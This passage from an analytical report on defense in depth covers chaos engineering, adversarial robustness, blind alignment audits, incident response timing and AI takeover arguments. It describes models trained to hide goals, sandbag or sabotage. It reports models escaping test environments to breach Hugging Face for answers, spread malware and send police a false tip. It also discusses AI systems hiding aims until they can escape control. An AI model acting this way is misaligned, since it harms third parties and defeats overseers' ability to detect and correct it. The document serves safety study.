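Eckhardt and Lee point out that extra votes make a majority decision worse on any case that more than half of the teams would get wrong. If 60 percent of the teams would fail on a case, a single version fails 60 percent of the time, a majority of three fails 65 percent of the time, and a majority of five fails 68 percent. Adding a layer doesn't have this effect when any one layer can prevent the harm by itself, provided that the new layer doesn't interfere with the others.

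OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, adds that a system with many layers is harder to think about as a whole, so its designers are more likely to make a mistake in the safety case. OscarD suggests that with a limited budget, it may be better to build one very strong layer than several weak ones. A commenter replied that safety engineers don't use defense in depth to justify weaker barriers, but to add a barrier even when the existing one seems excellent. Both points are reasonable, and the choice depends on how much the layers have in common. Several weak layers are hard to justify if the same cases are hard for all of them.

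People may also change their behavior when they know there is a backup. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that adding guards could make a nuclear site less secure. Guards may be less careful when they expect colleagues to notice whatever they miss, and managers who feel better protected may take bigger risks. More guards also make it more likely that one is a thief's accomplice. If one guard in a thousand is corrupt, a site with 10 guards has about a 1 percent chance of employing one, and a site with 50 has about a 5 percent chance.

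The 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger is an example of managers taking a bigger risk. According to Dulac and colleagues, they approved a launch in cold weather partly because each joint in the booster rockets had a second O-ring in case the first failed. Both rings in one joint failed, destroying the shuttle and killing its crew.

The guards who rely on their colleagues are an example of diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because others could act. Suppose a reviewer who works alone misses 10 percent of problems. If a second reviewer joins and each then misses 35 percent, the pair misses about 12 percent, even if their misses are independent. The pair does worse than the single reviewer once each misses more than about 32 percent.

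Something similar happens in teams of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks, some set in a consultancy. The teams were better at achieving business goals but departed more from the behavior that developers want. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) attributed part of this difference to diffusion of responsibility. Training a single model to behave well didn't automatically make a team of the same models behave well. Naming one agent as safety lead and giving the whole team a written safety specification each helped restore the good behavior.

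The researchers tested only Anthropic's Claude models, so teams of other models may behave differently. But developers who want to count one agent's review of another as a separate layer of defense need to measure how many problems the reviewer catches when it works in the team, because it may catch fewer there than alone.

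## Testing defenses against failures nobody anticipated

When the people who built a defense measure how many problems a reviewer catches, they tend to choose problems they already had in mind. Testers can instead pick failures at random, keep them secret from the designers, or plant a problem for auditors to find. They can also wait for a real event and compare it with a forecast made beforehand.

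### Breaking running software at random

Netflix has for years run a program called Chaos Monkey, which shuts down randomly chosen servers in its live service. In *Chaos Engineering* (2017), Netflix engineers define the practice as experimenting on a large software system to build confidence that it can withstand turbulent conditions. In larger exercises, called Chaos Kong, they simulate the loss of an entire region of Amazon's data centers.

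Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019) explain in *Automating chaos experiments in production* that many different faults make a service either return errors or slow down. Their software deliberately causes these two effects, so engineers don't have to imagine why a server might fail, much as structural engineers remove a column without asking what destroyed it.

Viewers should be able to start a video even when the service that records where they stopped watching fails. To test this in one experiment, the software makes the service fail for a random 1 percent of users, picks another 1 percent as a comparison group, and counts how many videos start successfully in each. Any experiment could cause an outage, so experiments run only during office hours and stop automatically if too many users have problems. Together, they can affect no more than 5 percent of the traffic in a region.

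The experiments revealed time limits that engineers had set wrongly and services that were more important than their owners had intended. In one case, the software delayed a service's replies by about 0.9 seconds. Programs at Netflix typically wait for replies using ten threads, each of which handles one request at a time. With that delay, ten threads can handle only about 11 requests a second, and the program turned away the rest. The time limit was too long for that number of threads and needed to be shortened.

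But random choice covers only the failures the tool can produce. The engineers once made a service return errors and found that the rest of the system coped. Later, the same service caused an incident when none of its servers appeared in the directory that other programs use to find them. The tool could inject only one kind of error at each point, so it could not have produced that failure.

The automatic experiments also skip failures that the engineers expect to hurt customers, such as the loss of a service with no backup response. And they can miss a fault that affects few people. If a fault blocks every video on a television that one user in 1,000 owns, successful video starts fall by only 0.1 percent, which is easy to mistake for chance.

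Failures can also combine in too many ways to test them all. Alvaro and Andrus's *Monkeys in lab coats* describes a study of how the Netflix app starts, which involves about 100 services. Testing every single failure and every pair would take 5,050 experiments, but there are about 10³⁰ possible combinations. Their method works backward from a successful start to find failures that could have prevented it. It found six critical bugs in 200 experiments, many of which random testing would have wasted on uninteresting faults. In *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing*, Alvaro and Tymon want software to select the faults so that ordinary engineers can run such tests too. The six bugs show that the builders had missed something, but they don't show how many bugs remain.

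Practitioners disagree about whether to run such experiments on a live service. According to the review *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), some think only real traffic can reveal how a system behaves, while others prefer to test an isolated copy because of the risk to users. The risk is a much stronger objection at a nuclear plant. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of whether a slowing turbine could still power the cooling pumps.

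### Keeping the failures secret from the designers

Designers can't prepare specifically for a failure that the testers have withheld. Researchers have studied this with image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. An attacker can fool a classifier by altering the picture in ways that wouldn't fool a person. The usual defense is to train the classifier on altered pictures, but researchers often tested this defense with the same kind of alteration used in training.

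Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, began a benchmark to correct this. They trained 48 classifiers against various attacks. They then scored defenses on six attacks meant only for testing, including simulated snow, fog and warping. The score for each attack compares the classifier with the best that training on that very attack could achieve, added up over six strengths of attack:

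score = 100 × (accuracy under attack) / (best accuracy after training on that attack)

A score of 100 therefore means that the classifier does as well as if its designers had known what was coming.

A classifier with no defense averaged 14.0 on the six attacks. The best average from training on either of the two standard attacks was 50.7. Classifiers trained on the attack they faced could score above 80, and often above 90. Training on one attack thus gave substantial protection against others, but much less than knowing the attack in advance. Training on both standard attacks at once took twice as much computing and raised the average only to 50.9.

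The most useful result for a safety argument comes from tests of the most common defense, which trains a classifier against attacks that change each pixel by no more than a set amount. As Kang and colleagues raised that amount from 4 to 32, the score on the attack used in training rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but the average on the withheld attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. Designers who looked only at the first score would have thought the defense was improving. A broader method, which randomly mixes ordinary alterations into the training pictures and trains on no attacks, did a little better than no defense, raising one classifier's average from 13.2 to 23.2.

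Later researchers made the idea more precise. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022), S is the set of alterations that the designers train for and T the set that the attacker can really use. The attacker is unforeseen if T contains everything in S and more. The expected loss from the worst alteration can then only be higher than the designers assumed:

loss under S ≤ loss under T

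*Position* (2024) describes a later benchmark with 18 attacks, but reports that there is little theory about when a defense will work against attacks its designers didn't foresee. Without such a theory, a defense's good score on those 18 attacks is weak evidence that it will stop a very different one.

Kang and colleagues say that their benchmark cannot guarantee that a defense will withstand every conceivable attack. They also advise developers not to train on its six attacks, because the scores would no longer measure how well a defense handles unforeseen attacks. Testers therefore need a supply of new failures, or have to keep the old ones secret.

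### Planting a problem for auditors to find

In a blind audit, one team gives a system a hidden problem and another team looks for it without knowing what it is. This tests the auditors, who are a generic defense because an AI developer hopes they will notice whatever is wrong with a new model.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams and one problem are too few to give a reliable success rate, and the same people can't play again once they know the answer.

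AI agents can play the same hidden-goal game repeatedly. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent working alone solved it 13 percent of the time, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents solved it 42 percent. A different agent found seven of ten behaviors that researchers had planted in other models. Anthropic warns that it also used the game to develop its agents, which may have inflated the results, and that planted behaviors may not resemble problems that arise naturally.

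Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to admit them. An agent investigated each model 16 times and then made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right. It succeeded 35.5 percent of the time when it could only chat with the model, and 58.0 percent with the best additional tool. With that tool, it succeeded on 86.6 percent of attempts for one group of models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it. The tool helped little or not at all with models that had learned from examples and had undergone the more effective training against confessing. The agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so an audit with a stronger model might find more.

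How often an audit succeeds thus depends on how the problem got into the model, which nobody knows when the problem is real. This matters when an audit finds nothing. Suppose auditors never raise false alarms, and a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model has a hidden problem. If the auditors catch 58 percent of such problems, a clean audit lowers that chance to about 10 percent. If they catch 10 percent, it lowers the chance only to about 18 percent.

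Auditors can also wrongly accuse harmless models of deliberately doing badly on tests. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) at the UK's AI Security Institute gave auditors five models, two that deliberately did badly on some tests and three that were harmless but had distracting quirks. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly and accused all three harmless models. When they could also train the models, they got two right, while flipping a coin would have got 2.5 right on average. The auditors did badly even though they knew what kind of problem to look for, but ten verdicts are too few to estimate how often such audits fail.

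An audit at Anthropic went better. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher using an auditing agent's reports correctly classified all five within two hours, which coin flips would do once in 32 attempts. The agent's summaries exposed only one saboteur. It had flagged clear sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but averaging its results across about 2,100 conversations hid that evidence. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the worst scores. The saboteurs weren't trained to hide what they were doing, so the result is only weak evidence that an audit would catch models that were.

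### Preparedness scores and a real pandemic

The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored how well countries could prevent, detect and respond to dangerous outbreaks. The COVID-19 pandemic began within months. Nobody had built the index for that virus, so the pandemic tested its scores as forecasts of how well generic defenses would work against a threat no tester had chosen.

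The Global Health Security Index did poorly in its first tests. It had ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second, and both suffered high death rates. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that neither this index nor a second set of preparedness scores correlated with how quickly countries detected the coronavirus or how many people died. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* reached a similar conclusion for OECD members, most of which are rich. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published tests found that the index had failed, and several linked higher scores to more deaths.

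This is partly because well-prepared countries count their dead more completely. Suppose 100 in every 100,000 people die in a well-prepared country that records 90 percent of the deaths, and 150 die in a poorly prepared one that records 40 percent. The official figures are 90 and 60, so the well-prepared country appears to have the higher death rate. Well-prepared countries also tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous for old people.

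*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrects for both, and for national income. The table shows, as a ratio, how the death rate 300 days after a country's first case differed when its score was 10 percent higher. A ratio below 1 means fewer deaths.

| Deaths counted | Ratio of death rates | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 1.03 | 0.93 to 1.14 |
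| Corrected for missing reports | 0.93 | 0.83 to 1.04 |
| Corrected for missing reports and age | 0.90 | 0.81 to 1.00 |

After both corrections, a 10 percent higher score was associated with about 10 percent fewer deaths, though the interval just includes no difference. The association was stronger after 100 days, with a ratio of 0.84.

The results also depend on when deaths are counted. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) looked at the larger countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores on the index had higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation had vanished by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores had lower death rates. Vaccination had begun by then, so the scores may partly reflect how well countries could deliver a vaccine once they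 had one. In *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes*, Boyce (2023) compared US states' scores on two indices with their deaths in three periods of 2020. Higher scores were associated with more reported deaths in the first period, and higher scores on one index were associated with fewer excess deaths in the second. Boyce found no other significant link.

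The age-adjusted results are more believable than the early ones, because incomplete records and age would both make well-prepared countries look worse than they were. But researchers who choose their corrections after an event can make a forecast hard to refute. The evidence would be stronger if the makers of the index had said in 2019 which deaths to count and how. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, which covers deaths up to 2024, uses the index's 2021 edition, so it can't test a forecast from before the pandemic. All these studies also examine only one virus, and a country that did well against COVID-19 might do badly against a disease that spreads through water.

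### Estimating the chance of something new

A record of past failures can show how often new kinds keep turning up. The estimate comes from Alan Turing, who developed it while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good. *STADS* (2018) applies it to software testing, using methods that ecologists developed for undiscovered species. If n is the number of failures on record and s the number of types that appear exactly once, then

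chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ s / n

Suppose a hospital has recorded 200 incidents, and eight types of incident have occurred only once. The chance that the next incident is of a type new to the hospital is about 8/200, or 4 percent. If the hospital has 40 incidents a year, it should expect a new type about every seven or eight months.

To see why this works, take one incident out of the record and ask whether its type appears among the other 199. It doesn't if the type occurred only once. Eight of the 200 incidents would therefore have been a surprise to someone who had seen all the rest. More formally, if type i makes up a share pᵢ of all incidents, the average value of s/n is

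Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

and the average chance that the next incident is new is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

These are almost equal, because 1 − pᵢ is close to 1 for the rare types that matter most. The first is slightly larger, so the estimate is conservative.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) recommends s/n for deciding when to release software, but s/n is an upper bound only on average. In the paper's simulation of a program with 20 equally common bugs and 50 reports, the estimate averaged 8.1 percent and the true figure 7.7 percent, but the estimate was at least as high as the true figure in only 57 percent of trials. The hospital's count of eight types could easily have been five or twelve by chance, which would give estimates from 2.5 to 6 percent.

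The method can also help before anything has gone wrong. Programmers often use a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs, and they can count each new way the program behaves as a new type. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that if no error has appeared, the estimated chance that the next input will produce new behavior is an upper bound on the chance that it will cause an error, since an error would be a new kind of behavior.

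Unlike Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category, the count of types seen once doesn't return to zero when analysts add a new type to their list, because the type stays in the count until it happens again. But the estimate doesn't measure how much damage a new type would do, and it depends on how people sort the incidents. If the hospital merged all its one-off medication errors into a single type, the 4 percent would fall, but patients would be no safer.

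The estimate's main assumption is that past and future incidents are all independent draws from the same mixture. A new drug, a new computer system or an attacker who changes tactics would break this assumption. Repairing a fault can also break it. If every tester of a program hits the same crash at the sign-in page, no type of incident occurs only once and the estimate is zero. Once the programmers fix the crash, users can reach parts of the program that no tester has run. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas therefore offer the estimate only for software in its current state.

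### The limits of the testers' imagination

A skeptic can object that whoever writes a test has to think of the failures in it, and will overlook the same things as the system's designers. This objection is stronger against some kinds of test than others.

With random fault injection, engineers don't have to imagine when and where failures will happen or which ones will coincide, but they still have to choose which types of failure to inject. Making a service slow or unavailable can cover thousands of causes nobody has listed. It doesn't cover a service that quickly returns wrong answers, unless someone thinks to inject those too.

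When testers withhold failures from a system's designers, the test depends on what the testers can imagine instead of what the designers can. This helps if the two groups think differently. Kang and colleagues' six attacks were new to the classifiers, but all of them altered a picture while leaving the object recognizable, as researchers in their field would expect. Testers from another profession, or more testers working separately, would probably find more failures.

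A blind audit depends on the imagination of two teams, the one that invents the problem and the one that decides where to look for it. In the study by Sheshadri and colleagues, some agents received the results of an automated tool that starts conversations from a list of 106 prepared instructions. The list drew their attention to some problems and away from others. With the tool's results, agents recognized models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 without them. But they recognized models with an unusual concern for animal welfare in only 37 attempts, compared with 60. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) similarly reports that what automated auditors elicit can depend on the background material they receive, such as a codebase or samples of the model's earlier behavior.

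Only real events avoid the objection, because nobody has to think of them first. But they may already have harmed people, and the record contains only events that have happened and been noticed.

Organizations can learn more from that record by looking at how each type of incident went the first time. Suppose the hospital's 200 incidents belong to 40 types. The 40 first occurrences are the closest it has to a sample of unanticipated failures, although staff may have foreseen some of them. If the hospital's general precautions prevented serious harm in 156 of the 160 repeats but only 34 of the 40 first occurrences, the rate to use for unlisted hazards is the 85 percent for first occurrences, not the 97.5 percent for repeats. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 71 to 93 percent. The comparison also leaves out failures that would be catastrophic the first time, because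 an organization that had one might not survive to record it.

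## Whether the harm can be stopped and undone in time

Monitoring, rollback and emergency response begin only after something has gone wrong, so they protect people only if they work faster than the harm. In symbols, the condition is

t_notice + t_decide + t_act + t_effect < t_harm

Once the trouble starts, people have to notice it, decide what to do, do it, and wait for it to take effect before the harm becomes permanent or unacceptable. When OpenAI rolled back its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, noticing the problem took more than half of the five-day response.

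To show that a system meets the condition, an engineer has to compare a slow response with a fast accident, because an average response time isn't enough. Suppose a team usually responds within 30 minutes but takes three hours on one night in twenty. If the harm becomes permanent after two hours, the defense fails one time in twenty, even though the average response time is well under two hours.

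How much harm a delay adds also depends on how the harm grows. If a fault breaks 100 machines an hour, a team that responds after twelve hours instead of ten faces 1,200 broken machines instead of 1,000. If the fault starts on one machine and spreads to others, so that the number broken doubles every hour, the same delay leaves the team with 4,096 instead of 1,024.

### Withdrawal, halting and repair

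Withdrawing a faulty product means ending its supply or switching it off. People often call this stopping the product, but it may not stop the harm. Halting the harm means that nobody suffers further damage, and repairing it means restoring what people have lost. A company that recalls contaminated baby food has withdrawn it once shops clear their shelves. But the harm continues until parents throw away the jars they have at home, and the children who are already sick still need treatment.

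The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which reviewers cited against DeepMind's safety case, shows that undoing a harm can take much longer than stopping it. CrowdStrike sells software that watches computers for attacks. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), it released an update at 04:09 UTC on July 19 to gather data on possible new attack techniques. The update was therefore part of a generic defense, but it contained faulty data that made Windows crash. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the company had relied on tests from March and reversed the update after 78 minutes.

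Few organizations could have withdrawn a release much faster, but the update had already crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, according to a Microsoft figure reported by GeekWire. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. If the crashes came at a steady rate, about 109,000 devices crashed each minute, so withdrawing the update after ten minutes would still have left more than a million machines broken.

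The withdrawal also did not fix many of the machines that had already crashed, because a computer could receive the corrected file only if it stayed running long enough to download it. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave a workaround for the others. Someone had to start each machine in safe mode, a stripped-down version of Windows, and delete the faulty file. If a quarter of the machines needed 15 minutes of a technician's time, the repairs took more than 500,000 hours. Meanwhile, the outage grounded flights and disrupted banks and hospitals.

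A staged release would have limited the damage. ABC News' *Crowdstrike blames update for letting bad data slip through* reports that CrowdStrike did not promise to stagger its updates until after the outage. If it had started with 1 percent of the same machines, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company could have seen the problem within minutes, because the crashes were immediate and obvious.

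CrowdStrike's repair also depended on the machines that the update had disabled. Similarly, in 1982, controllers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars new software that accidentally overwrote the data it used to point its antenna. They never regained contact, so they couldn't send a correction. A recovery plan is much stronger if it uses a separate route, such as a computer that returns to its previous settings by itself after several crashes.

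### Removing faults as they appear

If people can repair the harm from each failure, they can wait for faults to cause failures and fix them one by one. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, calculated how much safety this provides. Suppose a program starts with N faults, and the programmers remove each one as soon as it causes a failure. A fault that causes failures at a rate λ remains after T hours with probability e^(−λT), so on average it adds λe^(−λT) to the failure rate.

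This contribution is small if λ is large, because the programmers have probably already found the fault, and small if λ is tiny, because the fault rarely causes a failure. It is largest when λ is 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT). The average failure rate of the whole program after T hours is therefore at most

N / (eT)

With ten faults and 1,000 hours of use, the limit is about 0.0037 failures per hour, or one every 272 hours. Reducing it to one failure in a million hours would take about 3.7 million hours of use. A service running on 10,000 machines would accumulate that in about 15 days.

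The bound is useful for unlisted hazards because engineers don't need to know what the faults are or how often each one causes a failure. They need only an estimate of the number of faults, which they can base on similar programs. But the bound limits only the average failure rate. Bishop and Bloomfield's *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* extended the theory to the chance of getting through a further period without any failure. On the same assumptions, a fault has at most a one in four chance of first appearing in a second 1,000 hours. With ten such faults, the chance of a second 1,000 hours without a failure could therefore be as low as 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 percent.

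The bound also doesn't limit how bad a failure is. If the programmers remove every fault the first time it appears, ten faults can cause at most ten failures. That is a good result if each failure interrupts service for an hour, but not if one of them kills a thousand people. The result depends on a quick response. If the programmers take 30 days to notice and fix a fault that causes a failure every hour, it will cause about 720 failures instead of one.

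### Models that nobody can withdraw

An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A developer that publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, loses this ability because anyone can copy the files and run them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a July 2026 company statement that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn" and that it is very difficult to put safeguards on such models or monitor their use.

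Amodei's main example of a harm that happens faster than people can respond is a biological attack. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defense would take years even in the best case. If so, a developer that had published the model's weights couldn't withdraw the model or count on anyone else to stop the harm in time.

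Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including that open weights strengthen competition, but not with its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the question because it sells access to models whose weights it keeps private, although Amodei says the company has never called for a ban on open-weight models.

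Computer security provides some evidence for the companies' view, because the people responding to an attack can use published models too. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff used open-source models to contain the attack and reconstruct what had happened. Defenders can also fix a software vulnerability within hours or days. This is a stronger argument for open weights when the risk is a cyberattack than when it is a pandemic, because a faster diagnosis wouldn't make a vaccine arrive much sooner.

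A developer that offers a model through its own servers before publishing the weights can watch how people use it, but this trial only tests the model with its safeguards in place. Once people have the weights, they can remove those safeguards by training the model further. Amodei wants mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. For an open model, those tests have to provide most of the evidence, because nobody can recall the model if later evidence shows it is dangerous.

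### Harm during testing

Keeping a model private doesn't guarantee that people will notice harm in time. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities, which it ran without its usual safeguards. At first, the models could reach only an internal server that supplied software packages. They found an unknown vulnerability in that server's software, worked their way to a machine with internet access, and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They then broke in and took the answers from its production database.

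*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days, or more than 160 an hour. A person who spent one minute on each would need almost 300 hours to review them. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems, and OpenAI's security team separately noticed something unusual. But when Hugging Face announced the breach, it didn't know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It therefore could not shut down the model behind the attack. A week after its disclosure, OpenAI reported that the models had also got into four accounts on other services.

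Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the company found when it searched the records of its own tests. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public collection of software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems and stolen a security company's credentials, which the model used to get further into that company's systems. The stolen credentials still worked after PyPI removed the package.

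The search had missed some records, and Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

In another case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The list of forbidden actions was incomplete, as a hazard list can be. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that the police learned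 of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7. They found that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, so a generic defense did work, but it was part of the website and not of Anthropic's system.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the victims learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | July 2026, over about four and a half days | OpenAI's security team noticed unusual activity | Hugging Face detected it |
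| Three incidents at Anthropic | April 2026 at the earliest | July 24 | July 27, for the two organizations Anthropic could reach |
| Fourth incident at Anthropic | January 2026 | August | By September 9 |
| False tip to police | July 18, 2026 | By October 7 | October 7, after 81 days |

The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes its cases, including the tip, as having "minimal real-world impact". Both judgments can be right, because the delay would have mattered a great deal if the harm had been serious. In all of Anthropic's cases, noticing the problem took far longer than any other part of the response. The company already had records of what the models had done, but it did not examine them soon enough to avoid the delay.

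A defense can meet the timing condition by checking an action before it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a filter that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This filter would be useful in the incidents where the internet connection was a mistake. It probably wouldn't have stopped the false tip, because Haiku was supposed to be using the web. Anthropic responded to that problem with a broader measure, turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works.

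Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, apply the same idea to a fictional robot maker that uses an AI agent to write code. Suspending an agent caught sabotaging the code would stop it from writing more, but its earlier work might already be in the robots. The company therefore checks every change before accepting it. If it finds a problem later, it removes everything the agent has contributed since the last verified version and audits the robots it has already sold. Physical limits on the robots, which the code can't override, are meant to protect people from whatever gets past these checks. Barrett and colleagues still record faulty code as a residual risk, because a recall takes time.

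### Failures that allow only one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that some failures would leave no time for any response. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Barrett and colleagues break the argument into four claims:

1. Developers can reach superintelligence with current techniques.
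2. Such a system wouldn't reliably care whether people survive. Developers can't specify or inspect the goals that training produces, and almost any goal gives a system reasons to gain power.
3. The system could escape its developers' control and overpower humanity.
4. The first lethal failure would be final, and the system would hide its aims until people had already lost control.

Under the last claim, the timing condition can't be met, because people would notice the problem only after they could no longer act. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers can experiment safely on weaker systems, but they worry about the step from a system that couldn't defeat humanity to one that could, because methods that worked before that step have to work after it on the first attempt. Even Wildavsky, who usually preferred resilience, made an exception for some large-scale harm.

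The alignment researcher John Wentworth made a related argument in a 2022 essay about when iterative design fails. Engineers usually build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth thinks humanity will probably survive if this works for AI, and that researchers should therefore concentrate on the situations in which it doesn't. One is a sudden jump in abilities, which leaves no time for another attempt. Another is a system that deliberately behaves well while people are watching. People may also fail to recognize a problem that is in front of them.

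Bishop and Bloomfield's bound assumes that each fault causes failures at a constant rate, so a fault that hasn't appeared in a long time probably causes failures only rarely. But a system that waits for an opportunity has a failure rate of zero until the opportunity arrives, and then a very high one. A long record without failures would therefore be no evidence that a system isn't waiting.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, gave one of the best replies in 2022. He agreed with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but argued that they can still learn from earlier failures. Weaker systems may deceive people or seek power in ways that do little damage, and researchers can study those cases. Anthropic's incidents are a small example. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognizing that its target was real, while the newest of the three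 models stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic warns that this wasn't a controlled comparison.

Researchers may also get a warning because a system can misjudge its chances of success. If each new generation of models has hidden aims and a 10 percent chance of acting on them too early and being noticed, the chance of at least one warning over ten generations is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. This argument is much stronger if abilities grow gradually than if they jump, since a jump would leave few generations in which a warning could occur. It also assumes that developers would respond to a warning by fixing the cause, rather than just training the model until the visible behavior stopped.

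Another reply is aimed at the third claim. Developers could restrict what a model can reach, have other models check its work, and design these safeguards on the assumption that the model is trying to defeat them. If the safeguards held, people wouldn't need to get the model's aims right on the first try. But a single unforeseen ability might defeat all the safeguards, and the Hugging Face breach began when models found an unknown vulnerability in the part of the system meant to contain them.

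### An assurance method applied to the argument

Barrett and colleagues used the book's argument as a hard test for their method. The method extends Assurance 2.0 by asking whether decision-makers understand a safety case well enough to rely on it. They listed the main claims, looked at the evidence for each, and examined the simplifications behind them. For instance, they accept that AI abilities have grown with computing power and data, but doubt whether the trend will continue to superintelligence.

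They found that the method could be used on the argument, and it exposed a gap. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty banning the development of superintelligence. Even if the four claims are true, governments would still need reasons to think that a treaty is the best way to prevent the catastrophe and that they must sign it now. Barrett and colleagues say the book argues for these two points far less fully. They also suspect that nobody could dismiss every serious objection to the main argument. However, they only sketched the case, and Bloomfield helped create the method, so the exercise is limited evidence that it works.

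The comparison with ordinary engineering helps explain why the dispute is hard to settle. Regulators often license a reactor or aircraft before anyone has built it, relying on earlier designs, component tests and well-established theory. Superintelligence has no predecessors and no mature theory, so people can judge only the quality of the reasoning. If the argument is wrong, a treaty could delay medical and scientific advances for years. But a government could later withdraw from the treaty, whereas one that declined to sign could change its mind only if the catastrophe hadn't happened yet.

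Barrett and colleagues recommend iterative development or gradual deployment, so that people can learn as they go. But they also accept, as a good enough simplification, that a powerful system with harmful aims would hide them until it was confident of winning. If so, gradual deployment could reveal ordinary faults and poorly judged early attempts to win, but a system that judged its chances well would look safe at every stage. Developers would need evidence that doesn't depend on the system's behavior, such as evidence from inspecting its goals directly, and Barrett and colleagues note that researchers don't yet have the techniques to do this.
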